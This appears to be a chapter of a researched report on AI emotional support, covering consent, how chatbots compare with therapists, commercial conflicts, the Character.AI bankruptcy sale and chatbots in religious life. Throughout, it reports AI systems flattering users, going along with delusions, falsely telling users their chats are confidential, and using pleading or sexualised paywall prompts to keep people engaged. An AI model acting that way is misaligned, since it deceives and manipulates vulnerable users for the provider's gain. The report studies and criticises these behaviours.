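Experiments can test the claim that use creates its own demand. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Yaoxi Shi and colleagues, August 2026) includes three studies with 1,951 people. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, people expected the stranger to be more supportive but more judgmental. They also thought the AI would be better at keeping a secret, a belief that companies should correct if they store or review conversations.

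Two of the studies then assigned people a partner at random, regardless of their choice, and analysed 944 five-minute text conversations. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one were 1.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a stranger. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did no better than a stranger on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. Those who got the AI were still about half a point more satisfied, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

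An automated rating scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference lay in how people received the replies. This doesn't show that choosing improves the experience, because the researchers randomised people's partners but couldn't randomise their preferences, and those who picked the AI may simply have been people who like AI.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared regardless of what people had originally chosen. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence: earlier experiences shape later choices.

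However, the study's own counts suggest that the gap came more from talking to a stranger than from talking to an AI. In the AI group, 68% had chosen an AI before the conversation, and that share rose by only about two points afterward, even though the conversation improved people's opinion of the AI's emotional support. In the stranger group, the share fell from 62% to 45.5%. (The second question was worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.) People found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, which may have made them more willing to talk to one again.

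Shi and colleagues found a clearer effect when they analysed the 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which assigned 981 people a type of topic to discuss with ChatGPT each day. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a person.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
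| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences moved from humans to AI "only when conversations turned personal". People who talked about impersonal matters barely changed. But those who could talk about anything moved towards AI almost as much as the personal group, although a language model classed only about 10% of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. The move away from people in this unrestricted group was smaller, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it statistically from the impersonal group's.

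These results support the claim that using an AI affects people's willingness to keep using it, but they only cover what people said they would do, and most participants would still go to a person. A changed preference also doesn't prove that anything improper happened. People who learn to swim usually become keener on swimming, and the participants may have found that ChatGPT was better to talk to than they had assumed.

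The preference is weaker evidence of consent if it grew because the AI told people what they wanted to hear. Participants whose AI validated their feelings one standard deviation more often than average had about twice the odds of choosing an AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who confide more will naturally receive more validation. The result also doesn't show how much of the change came from learning something true about the product. If the widow stays because she has learned that her companion helps her sleep, that is good evidence of consent, but it is much weaker evidence if she stays because the companion agrees with everything she says.

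### Drifting into it

Many people who get emotional support from an AI never signed up for it. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community devoted to AI companionship, which suggests that most members formed these relationships unintentionally, through ordinary conversations with products such as ChatGPT. The participants who could discuss anything come closest to an experimental test of this. Nobody told them to confide in ChatGPT, but some did, and their preferences changed.

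A widow might ask an assistant how to close her husband's bank account and mention that she can't face the phone call. The assistant answers kindly, and the next night she tells it a little more. She chose to send each message without ever deciding to make the assistant her confidant.

When a woman mentions a death while asking an AI assistant for help with a bank, the assistant doesn't need her formal consent to answer kindly, since she raised the subject and can drop it. Getting her agreement becomes more important when the assistant takes on a new role, for example by bringing up the anniversary of the death unprompted or messaging her every evening, because she asked only for help with the bank.

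### Grief, illness and childhood

Psychiatrists usually assess four abilities when they judge someone's capacity to decide: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice. The level required depends on the decision, so a person may be able to agree to a blood test but not to risky surgery.

Grief rarely removes a person's ability to consent. We let widows sell houses and plan funerals, and it would be insulting to stop one from talking to a chatbot. But someone who has not slept for days may struggle to see that a warning about dependence applies to her. It would be reasonable to let her start using the chatbot at once but make her wait a few days before buying a year's subscription.

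Similarly, a diagnosis of mental illness doesn't settle whether someone can consent. People with major depression consented to the Therabot trial, and many depressed people understand what a therapy app is. But a man in a psychotic episode who believes the chatbot is a divine messenger doesn't know what he is agreeing to, however clear the sign-up screen is. Or he may have been well when he signed up and become ill later. Doctors sometimes deal with such changes through advance directives, in which patients say while they are well how they want to be treated when they are not. An app could offer a version of this, letting someone with bipolar disorder ask it in a good month to refuse conversations after midnight if his messages become frantic.

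Children can't give full consent on their own, so doctors normally ask a parent for permission and the child for agreement. This works for a single operation, which a parent can picture, but less well for a chatbot whose role keeps changing. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used the same companion as a listener when friends were unavailable, a caregiver when they were upset and a partner in romantic roleplay. A parent who approved the chatbot as a way to chat with cartoon characters has not agreed to all of these uses.

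Teenagers also have less settled values by which to judge the change. If an AI affects what a 14-year-old wants from friendship, she may have no earlier adult view to return to. Evidence on how AI companions affect teenagers is limited. De Freitas and colleagues studied manipulative farewells in adults and left the study of adolescents, who may be more vulnerable, to future research. Bhat's survey did not record respondents' ages.

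### Nobody signs a form to make a friend

This reasoning may seem to rule out too much. A post on the BMJ's blog responds to an argument that women can't give informed consent to abortion because it may transform them. It points out that, by the same logic, people couldn't consent to parenthood, migration or changing religion. Friends also change what we want, without any formal disclosure beforehand.

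The objection succeeds against the strongest form of the sign-up argument. But if consent required people to foresee how a relationship would change them, nobody could consent to a friendship. We also don't usually ask for informed consent before influencing people in ordinary ways, such as when governments run advertisements against smoking.

A companion app may need more consent than a friend does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for a demanding form of consent is stronger when the risk is greater, the matter is more private, the values involved are more controversial, and the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A company that profits from longer conversations has a conflict of interest, and nobody else sees what its chatbot tells a user. A request for help with a recipe raises little concern on any of these points, so the same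 assistant may need careful consent for one use and none for another.

Companies also have a power that friends lack. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) notes that the provider sets a companion's tone, limits and style, and can later redefine or withdraw them. A friend can change or leave, but no third party can change her personality overnight.

Many religions ask for something like informed consent. Adults who want to become Catholic usually spend months in preparation, and rabbis traditionally make sure that would-be converts know what they are taking on. These customs give newcomers time and a chance to turn back, even though no one can know in advance what a life of faith will be like.

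### Asking again, and making it easy to leave

One proposed remedy is dynamic consent, which medical researchers developed so that people who had donated tissue or data could revisit their decisions as new uses arose. Bhat proposes applying it to AI companions through repeated opt-ins, prompts to renegotiate and checks on how the user is feeling. The companions would ask users about the emotional pace and remind them that they are in control.

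Asking for consent again works well when the product has changed, but less well when the user has. *Large Language Lovers* describes people who worked to recover their companions after updates had altered them, and a user who agreed to the old version has not agreed to the new one. But if six months of conversation have made the widow want the companion more, she will probably say yes, and those conversations will have influenced her answer just as they influenced her decision to stay.

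A company could reduce this problem by changing how it asks. The company should ask the user outside the conversation whether she still wants the companion, because the question is too close to pleading when the companion asks it. The company should also tell her how many hours she spent on the app last month and what she said in January that she hoped to get from it. A few days' break before she answers might help. Prompts have to be rare, or people will dismiss them as they dismiss cookie notices. Bhat proposed dynamic consent without testing it, so its effect on what people choose is unknown.

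Separate permission for emotional features has firmer support. Kirk and colleagues could set a chatbot's relationship-seeking with a single number, and turning it up increased users' attachment, so a company could plausibly offer this as a setting and explain what it does. The appeal of warmth faded over the month, so a company that asks for permission only on the first night will ask when that appeal is strongest. It would be better to start the setting at a modest level and ask again after a few weeks.

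The reason to ask separately about memory is that it can lead people to disclose more and makes leaving harder. The trials by Kirk and by Akbulut and their colleagues did not support Bhat's argument that memory also strengthens users' attachment. Participants in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) described having trouble managing or deleting their shared histories after a breakup. The paper recommends letting people delete intimate records without losing the relationship, which would allow the widow to withdraw one permission and keep the rest.

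Of these remedies, making it easy to leave depends least on what users can predict or understand, and it reduces the harm from mistakes they make at sign-up. At a minimum, the system should say goodbye without pressing them to stay, let them delete their account without showing them a message about lost love, and let them keep a copy of anything they want.

This still won't be enough for someone like the person who deleted the app three times. He might want a lock that he can set in the morning and can't undo that night. Letting people bind themselves this way is compatible with their right to change their minds and withdraw, because that right protects them from being trapped in something they no longer want. A lock that keeps him out of an app for one night doesn't trap him in it, as a contract that made him keep talking would.

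## How does an AI's influence differ from that of a therapist or a friend?

People starting therapy can't foresee how it will change them, and neither can new users of a chatbot. Society still lets people consent to therapy, partly because therapists have duties that hold whatever the client has signed. For example, a consent form doesn't excuse a therapist who sells a client's secrets. A friend isn't bound by such rules, but usually shares years of history with the person and has a lot to lose by treating them badly. An AI system can fill some of both roles, but neither safeguard automatically applies to it.

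### What each of them owes her

The table compares what the widow could expect from a licensed therapist in the United States, a friend and an AI system. The details vary between states and countries.

| | Therapist | Friend | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and licence | Supervised training and a licence that a board can revoke | None | No licence; training on text and ratings |
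| Confidentiality | A legal duty, with exceptions for danger | A matter of trust | Depends on the company's privacy policy and data law |
| Legal privilege | Yes, with exceptions | None | None |
| Loyalty | Must put the client's interests first | Expected, in both directions | No general duty |
| Personal relationship | Sex forbidden, friendship and business restricted | The whole point | A selling point of some products |
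| Supervision | Licensing board, colleagues, often a supervisor | Family and other friends may notice trouble | Mostly the company's own checks |
| Referral | Must refer problems beyond her competence | May suggest a professional | May suggest one, but rarely arranges it |
| Danger | Must often act to protect the client or others | Usually no legal duty, but can come round | Usually gives a helpline number |
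| Ending | Planned, with a duty not to abandon the client | Drift, quarrel or death | The user stops, or the company closes or changes the product |

Privilege is probably the least familiar of these protections. It generally lets a client stop her therapist from revealing in court what she said in confidence, and the US Supreme Court recognised it for psychotherapy in 1996. A similar privilege covers conversations with clergy in many places, but none covers conversations with chatbots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in 2025 that a court could make the company hand over users' most sensitive chats. If the widow's in-laws contest the will, their lawyer would probably find it easier to get her chat records than her therapist's notes.

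Some chatbots have presented themselves as therapists. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Character.AI character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" had nearly 20 million chats. When the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested the platform's five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters, all five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). One wrote that "anything you share here stays just between you and me."

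American psychologists may not have sex with a client, or with a former client for at least two years after therapy ends, because someone who has confided so much is easy to exploit. An AI companion, by contrast, can offer therapy-like comfort and romance in the same evening. A general-purpose assistant has a milder version of the problem, since it may help a widow with a bank form, then console her, then advise her about her brother-in-law, and nobody has settled which role's rules apply at each point. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) avoid having to choose a role by judging the relationship between a person and an assistant on values that also mark good human relationships, namely benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. This approach covers more cases than a therapist's code but is much harder to enforce, because a licensing board can more easily establish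 whether a therapist slept with a client than whether she helped the client flourish.

It is also harder to hold an AI's maker accountable than a therapist. A client who thinks her therapist mistreated her can complain to a licensing board without hiring a lawyer, and the board can stop the therapist from practising. *Irresponsible Counselors*, an essay by Bertina and Shakeri (2026), who work for a small AI company, overstates the problem by arguing that people who take an AI's advice enter a counselling relationship in which nobody is clearly responsible. Users can sue the maker of any commercial chatbot, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive.

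### Do chatbots keep a therapist's rules?

A chatbot could behave like a good therapist even if no law required it to. Moore and colleagues tested whether language models do. They drew 17 features of good care from ten clinical guidelines and manuals, gave these to the models as instructions to help each perform as well as possible, and then ran two experiments.

To test for stigma, researchers gave five models short descriptions, taken from a US survey, of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary worries. They then asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, 75% of the time. All five answered that they would be unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. None gave stigmatising answers about the people with ordinary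 worries.

These answers are weak evidence about how a chatbot treats clients. GPT-4o has no family, so a question about someone marrying into it is purely hypothetical, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not match what a model does elsewhere.

The other experiment came closer to therapy. With a psychiatrist's help, the researchers wrote ten messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive behaviour, and decided in advance what a safe reply would include or leave out. In one message, someone who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, and a safe reply doesn't name any. In another, a man wonders why everyone treats him normally when he knows he is dead.

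GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models handled mania well but delusions badly, and GPT-4o got only about 45% of the delusion cases right. None of the models told the man who believed he was dead that he was alive. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy or support did even worse, replying appropriately around 50% of the time. One of them, Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, sympathised with the man's difficult feelings "after passing away."

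Ten messages can't measure a therapist's skill, and a clinician might reasonably explore a delusion before contradicting it. Still, the human therapists mostly met the standard. The results also matter for how we read the Therabot trial, which found large benefits. Chatbots on app stores don't screen their users, whereas the trial, as Moore and colleagues point out, excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis.

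Longer conversations reveal other problems. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethics Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University had seven trained peer counsellors hold sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama that had instructions to use cognitive behavioural therapy. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed simulated sessions for breaches of professional ethics. The team identified 15 kinds of breach in five groups:

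- applying stock techniques without regard to the person's circumstances
- dominating the conversation or reinforcing false beliefs
- feigning empathy with phrases such as "I understand"
- showing bias about gender, culture or religion
- handling crises badly, for example by failing to refer someone to help

This list of what can go wrong doesn't show how often each breach happens in ordinary use. The item on empathy is also open to dispute. Human therapists sometimes say "I understand" when their minds are wandering, and a user who knows she is talking to a program may take the phrase as politeness. It is more serious if the phrase leads her to believe that the program feels for her. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious.

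All these models are now old. Moore and colleagues found that bigger models were no safer overall, although the Llama 3.1 models did much better than Llama 2. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians found an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. That was the company's own test, on conversations it had selected, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. The exact percentages from 2025 therefore shouldn't be used to judge a chatbot released in late 2026. The types of failure are more likely to persist, especially going along with delusions, because this resembles sycophancy, which training on approval tends to encourage.

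### The case for the chatbot

Comparing a chatbot with a good therapist is unfair if the person can't get a therapist. The widow, for example, may be choosing between a chatbot tonight and an appointment in two months. Moore and colleagues, who conclude that language models should not replace therapists, also report that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, often because of cost, stigma or a shortage of services. A session without insurance commonly costs more than $100.

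Many people with mental illnesses say that chatbots help them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with diagnosed conditions who use language models. Almost half had used one for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. In another survey, of more than a thousand Replika users, some credited the app with keeping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbots, but anyone proposing to ban such uses would have to take them into account.

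People also fear judgement less when they talk to an AI. A client may hide her drinking from a therapist because she wants the therapist to think well of her, or keep quiet about suicidal thoughts because she fears being hospitalised. The therapist's power to act on danger protects people, but it can also discourage them from speaking openly. People may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else because it can do little more than give them a phone number.

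AI-written replies also score well for empathy. Bertina and Shakeri describe a preregistered study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns with the columnists' own. People rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete, helpful and empathetic, but still said they would rather consult a human about their own problems. In one meta-analysis, AI replies were rated 0.55 standard deviations more empathetic than human replies, mostly by raters who didn't know who or what had written them. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would be rated more empathetic than a random human reply about 65% of the time.

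Blind ratings are good evidence that a chatbot's replies come across as caring, but weaker evidence of what it is like to receive them. Raters usually judge a single reply to somebody else's problem. The chatbot can also easily write four attentive paragraphs, while a columnist or busy doctor writes briefly. A friend's clumsy text may comfort a widow more than a chatbot's reply because the friend stopped what she was doing to send it.

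Human professionals fail too. Moore and colleagues note that clinicians' own stigma leads to worse care and misdiagnosis, and that racial bias has led to excessive diagnosis in some groups. Reviews of psychotherapy usually find that 5% to 10% of adult clients get worse during treatment. Every year, licensing boards revoke the licences of some therapists for sleeping with their clients or cheating them. One comparison that Moore and colleagues cite found that language models behave more like low-quality therapists than high-quality ones, but low-quality therapists can also be licensed and in demand. Professional rules don't guarantee good care, but they give clients some recourse when care goes wrong and give therapists a reason to be careful.

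### Always available, everywhere at once, and without needs

A better chatbot could meet most of the standards that Moore and colleagues tested. Other differences would remain even if it did.

Someone who sees a therapist for 50 minutes a week has the rest of the week to practise what they discussed, and several of the manuals that Moore and colleagues reviewed prescribe homework for that purpose. A chatbot is always available. According to a court filing that Smalley (2026) describes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, users of Character.AI typically spend two hours a day on the platform. That is 14 hours a week, about 17 times as long as a weekly therapy session, and even a gentle influence can add up at that rate. Friends are available more often than therapists, but they also sleep and go to work. A widow, for example, has to get through some evenings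 without them, and may find that she can.

An AI system repeats the same habits with all its users, which matters as much as its availability. A therapist with 30 clients and a bad habit that seriously harms one client in a thousand will probably retire without ever doing serious harm. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users in October 2026, and the same habit in its chatbots would seriously harm 12,000 of them. Therapists also make different mistakes from one another, so a client who gets bad advice can ask someone else. But in Moore and colleagues' test, a man who believed he was dead could have tried all five models without being corrected.

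Because an assistant brings the same habits to every conversation, it can also influence both sides of a quarrel. If the widow and her sister fall out over Christmas and each confides in the same agreeable assistant, it may tell both of them that they are right. A mutual friend who did this would soon be found out. The advantage of a single system is that its maker can test it before release and correct a fault for everyone at once, which is impossible with therapists. Whether these shared habits help or harm users therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is looking for the faults.

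An AI system also has no needs of its own, as far as anyone knows, and that is much of its appeal. The widow can tell it the same story about the hospital forty times without wearing it out or owing it anything. She has to take turns with her sister, but taking turns is also how people stay part of each other's lives. When her sister says "I can't talk about this tonight", the widow learns something true about another person. Moore and colleagues think that a working alliance between therapist and client may need someone with an identity and something at stake. A therapist has her reputation, her licence and her conscience at stake. But therapists also keep their own needs out of the session, so the lack of needs separates an AI from a friend more than from a professional.

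Some AI companions act as if they have needs. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) include "high attachment anxiety" and a tendency to make users feel protective among the traits that could do harm. They quote a Replika user who stopped talking to his companion for a day after realising that it depended on him. He knew it was a program, but worried about leaving it curled up in a corner for ever if he died. Such a companion burdens its user with worry that helps nobody, whereas friends benefit from looking after each other.

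Knox and colleagues trace each trait back to possible causes, such as training for engagement, and forward to harms such as reduced autonomy. They count something as harmful only if it leaves people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The comparison with a better design is useful because it prevents a company from defending a pleading chatbot by saying that a lonely user would otherwise have nobody. They acknowledge that most of the causal links are hypotheses.

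### Whose interests come first?

In 2016 a company that sold diamonds advertised for an expert in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, for example to stop drinking. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method, publicly objected, writing that it should never be used to sell products or to get people to do something that benefits the provider. The company would have asked the same sympathetic questions as a counsellor, but the ethical difference was that it would have used the answers to benefit itself rather than the person answering.

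In *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, Kong and Moon (2025) asked five language models for help using motivational interviewing to sell things. Every model helped when the product was neutral, such as diamonds or books, but they refused more often than they helped when it was alcohol or tobacco. GPT-4o scored 95% on a test of the method, so its knowledge of the technique was much better than its application of the ethics. The models are outdated, and helping a salesman is less serious than exploiting a client. But a company could instruct its own chatbot to sell this way, and the person it was counselling might never know.

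A therapist makes money from her clients too, and one who charges by the session has a reason to keep them coming. She is supposed to be restrained by a duty of loyalty, which makes her what lawyers call a fiduciary. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries". He argued that the law forbids doctors and lawyers to use what they learn against their clients because clients have to reveal sensitive things to get help and can't easily check the work they rely on. He thought people were in much the same position with companies that hold their data.

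The argument fits AI companions better than it fits the search engines and social networks Balkin had in mind. The widow tells her companion what she said to her husband on his last night, which reveals more than a search for "grief" would. The companion also replies, which gives its maker a way to use what she has revealed. A duty of loyalty would cover tricks that legislators haven't thought of yet. For instance, it would forbid a company to time a subscription offer for her loneliest evening, even if no rule specifically banned the practice.

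The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a business earns more when users stay longer, its directors can't be fully loyal to both users and shareholders. Defenders of a legal duty to users reply that it would come first, because directors must obey the law whatever shareholders want. That resolves the formal conflict, but a court would still have to decide when a profitable feature became disloyal, often without seeing the experiments behind it.

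Loyalty is also harder to define for an AI company than for a lawyer, whose client usually wants to win the case. If the widow's wishes in July differ from those in January, the company needs to know which to follow. A company that feared lawsuits might decide for her, which could turn a duty meant to protect her into paternalism. The duty is most useful as a prohibition, because a company can know that it shouldn't exploit her grief for money without knowing what is best for her.

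In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), Figueroa, a law lecturer at Durham University, proposes a narrower prohibition of this kind. He wants the law to separate commercial from non-commercial conversation and to ban undisclosed promotion in intimate exchanges. Suppose a user tells her AI companion she feels ugly, and it replies sympathetically, then recommends a face cream without disclosing that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. Figueroa would object even if everything it said about the cream were true, because the user took the conversation for support and the company used the signs of support (the tone, the concern, the memory of what she said) to sell to her.

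His main example is an AI companion that promoted its own paid subscription. The researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship. Within three minutes, after sixteen messages, it told her it missed her and offered a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture that she could see clearly only by paying for a subscription.

Figueroa argues that existing law supports his ban. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices treats hiding commercial intent as misleading when it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. He acknowledges that companion apps have not yet fully adopted advertising inside conversations, although OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. He wants rules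 in place before companies depend on the revenue.

The proposal to ban undisclosed promotion is modest and easy to defend, since few people would support secret advertising to the bereaved. It would still permit a labelled advertisement for grief jewellery seconds after a user describes a funeral. A ban on all promotion would prevent this, but advertising also pays for free versions, which matter most to people who can't afford therapy.

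It is also hard to say where an intimate conversation begins. If the widow asks an assistant which florist delivers on Sundays, she wants a commercial answer, even if she has been crying to it about her husband. The larger commercial interest is in her attachment, which is profitable for a company that sells subscriptions even without advertisements. Every warm reply therefore promotes the product, including the sincere-sounding ones that nobody would label. Figueroa's rule would be easier to apply to the blurred selfie than to the goodnight message that keeps her talking.

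### How it ends

Good therapists work towards not being needed. They discuss the last session well in advance, and under their code of ethics, American psychologists should plan for their clients' care in case they themselves fall ill, move or die. Dropping a client in the middle of a crisis can amount to abandonment, which is grounds for discipline. Friendships mostly end less formally, but people know roughly what it means when a friend moves away.

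AI companions can fail users by never ending or by ending without warning. Knox and colleagues count the absence of a natural endpoint as a harmful trait, because users can feel guilty about leaving a companion that would otherwise wait for them indefinitely. Programming a companion to die would be cruel, judging by the children who grieved for neglected Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis found a partner and moved out instead, and Knox and colleagues suggest that such a happy departure might make parting easier. It might, but users would also have to recognize the departure as another fiction.

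Another danger is that a companion app may close suddenly. Figueroa mentions a popular "boyfriend app" in China whose closure in 2023 distressed a group of women who used it. Manzini and colleagues list, among the risks of relationships with AI assistants, that users may become dependent without an adequate commitment to their needs. Companies rarely promise to keep a companion running.

Private conversations with a chatbot can be put up for sale, as happened at Character.AI. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell or license substantially everything it owned. That included the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors, Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million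 minors' accounts Tuesday*. A chatbot on the platform had described itself to users as a "confidential space", but the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and found signs in it that the company could sell at least some chats.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, lists some of them:

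- effective age checks
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no training of models on chats beyond what users had agreed to
- a way to refuse targeted advertising that applies to the whole account, whatever device someone uses

Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract Character.ai filed on 5 November contained none of the attorneys general's nine conditions on user data. The opening bid, $10 million from a company formed the day before it was selected, also placed no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the chats. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that state law bars Character.ai from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those users wrote as minors.

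The court has so far given the states part of what they wanted. It approved the auction rules on 4 November over their objections. But it also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. When the company tried to keep the opening bidder's backer secret, the judge approved the bid on the condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

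The same bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million for the platform, its AI models and its brand. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so people can keep their characters and histories, and that accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. The judge will hear arguments on 7 and 8 December.

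Leaving out minors' accounts is a real but incomplete concession. Children who gave a false age may have accounts that the company treats as adult, and someone who confided in a character at 15 may now be 18. The chats may also survive in the models. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company trained its models on users' conversations, and that a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. There is some precedent for going further. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission had WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built on personal information it had collected from children.

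The company has a point about continuity. If the court ordered it to delete every chat, users' secrets would be safer, but many people would lose a companion overnight. A therapist who closes her practice faces the same problem and can usually resolve it with each client individually. She tells clients in advance, helps them find someone new and, if they agree, sends on their notes. The new therapist owes them the same confidentiality. The court could give Character.AI's users a similar choice by letting each adult either move to the new owner or take a copy of their chats and have the originals deleted. The buyer would also have to accept binding limits on how it uses the chats that remain. So far the company has said publicly that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but that protects users less than a term in the contract or sale order that a court could enforce.

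## How do AI systems already influence religious and spiritual life?

Chatbots now do some of the work of clergy, who, like therapists, hear people's secrets and advise them in crises. Users had held more than 13 million conversations with a Jesus Christ character on Character.AI by January 2026, according to *MessAIah*, an essay that imagines an AI pastor but also collects figures on real systems.

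A chatbot can influence a user's faith in at least four ways. It may leave religion out of an answer where religion would have mattered to the user (omission), or encourage people towards some faiths more than others (tilt between faiths). It may also speak as someone the user reveres (borrowed sacred authority), or agree that God or a spirit has given the user a personal message or mission (confirmation of private revelation).

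### Who asks, and what they ask

ChatGPT receives about 70 million questions about religion a week, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). That is about 0.4% of all messages at the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion a day. Between September 2025 and September 2026, 45% of the religious questions concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. Half of the questions about Christianity were attempts to understand the Bible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. The article adds that some people may be asking about a faith other than their own, so the figures don't show how many users belong to each religion.

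*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking of topics late at night and stayed higher until dawn. The researchers published ranks rather than counts, so part of the rise may only mean that people stop asking about work at night.

About a third of practising Christians in the United States had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month, according to a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by Barna, a company that studies American religion. Roughly four in ten said AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 30% of all adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet 83% of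 practising Christians worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, and 72% about it replacing pastors. Barna produced this research with Gloo, which sells technology to churches.

Some people turn to a chatbot after a religious teacher has failed them. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes a family in Chennai whose 27-year-old relative died in a car crash. A well-known guru told her mother that the death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family thought this was cruel and turned to ChatGPT, which they found easier because it didn't judge them. They have since found a compassionate guru, but his time is limited.

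### Are religious people more open to AI advice?

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, April 2026) found that more religious people tended to seek moral advice from AI chatbots more often, based on two preregistered surveys of 695 US adults in total. Participants reported how often they sought this advice, and how often they prayed and attended services, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation was 0.31 in March 2025 and 0.33 that September, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When participants instead rated how religious they were, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.27.

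The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that one measure accounts for, is about a tenth for religious practice and less for self-rated religiosity. Knowing that the widow goes to Mass would therefore help us only a little in predicting whether she consults a chatbot. The link remained after adjustment for age, education, income and politics.

Most of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots for moral advice seems to reflect a general habit of seeking advice. People who prayed and attended services more also sought more moral advice from human and other non-religious sources, and chatbots are another such source. Trust in chatbots as moral authorities accounted for less of the link. This suggests that devout people use AI alongside their other advisers rather than in place of them. But some people choose high numbers on every "how often" question, which would make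 them look both devout and keen on advice.

Both surveys also collected data at only one point in time, so they can't show that religion makes anyone consult AI. More than half of the participants were Christian, and only four in each survey were Muslim. The questions were about moral advice, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague may never ask it how to pray. Still, the result is consistent with Luettgau and colleagues' finding that believers were more likely to follow an assistant's personal advice.

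### Leaving religion out

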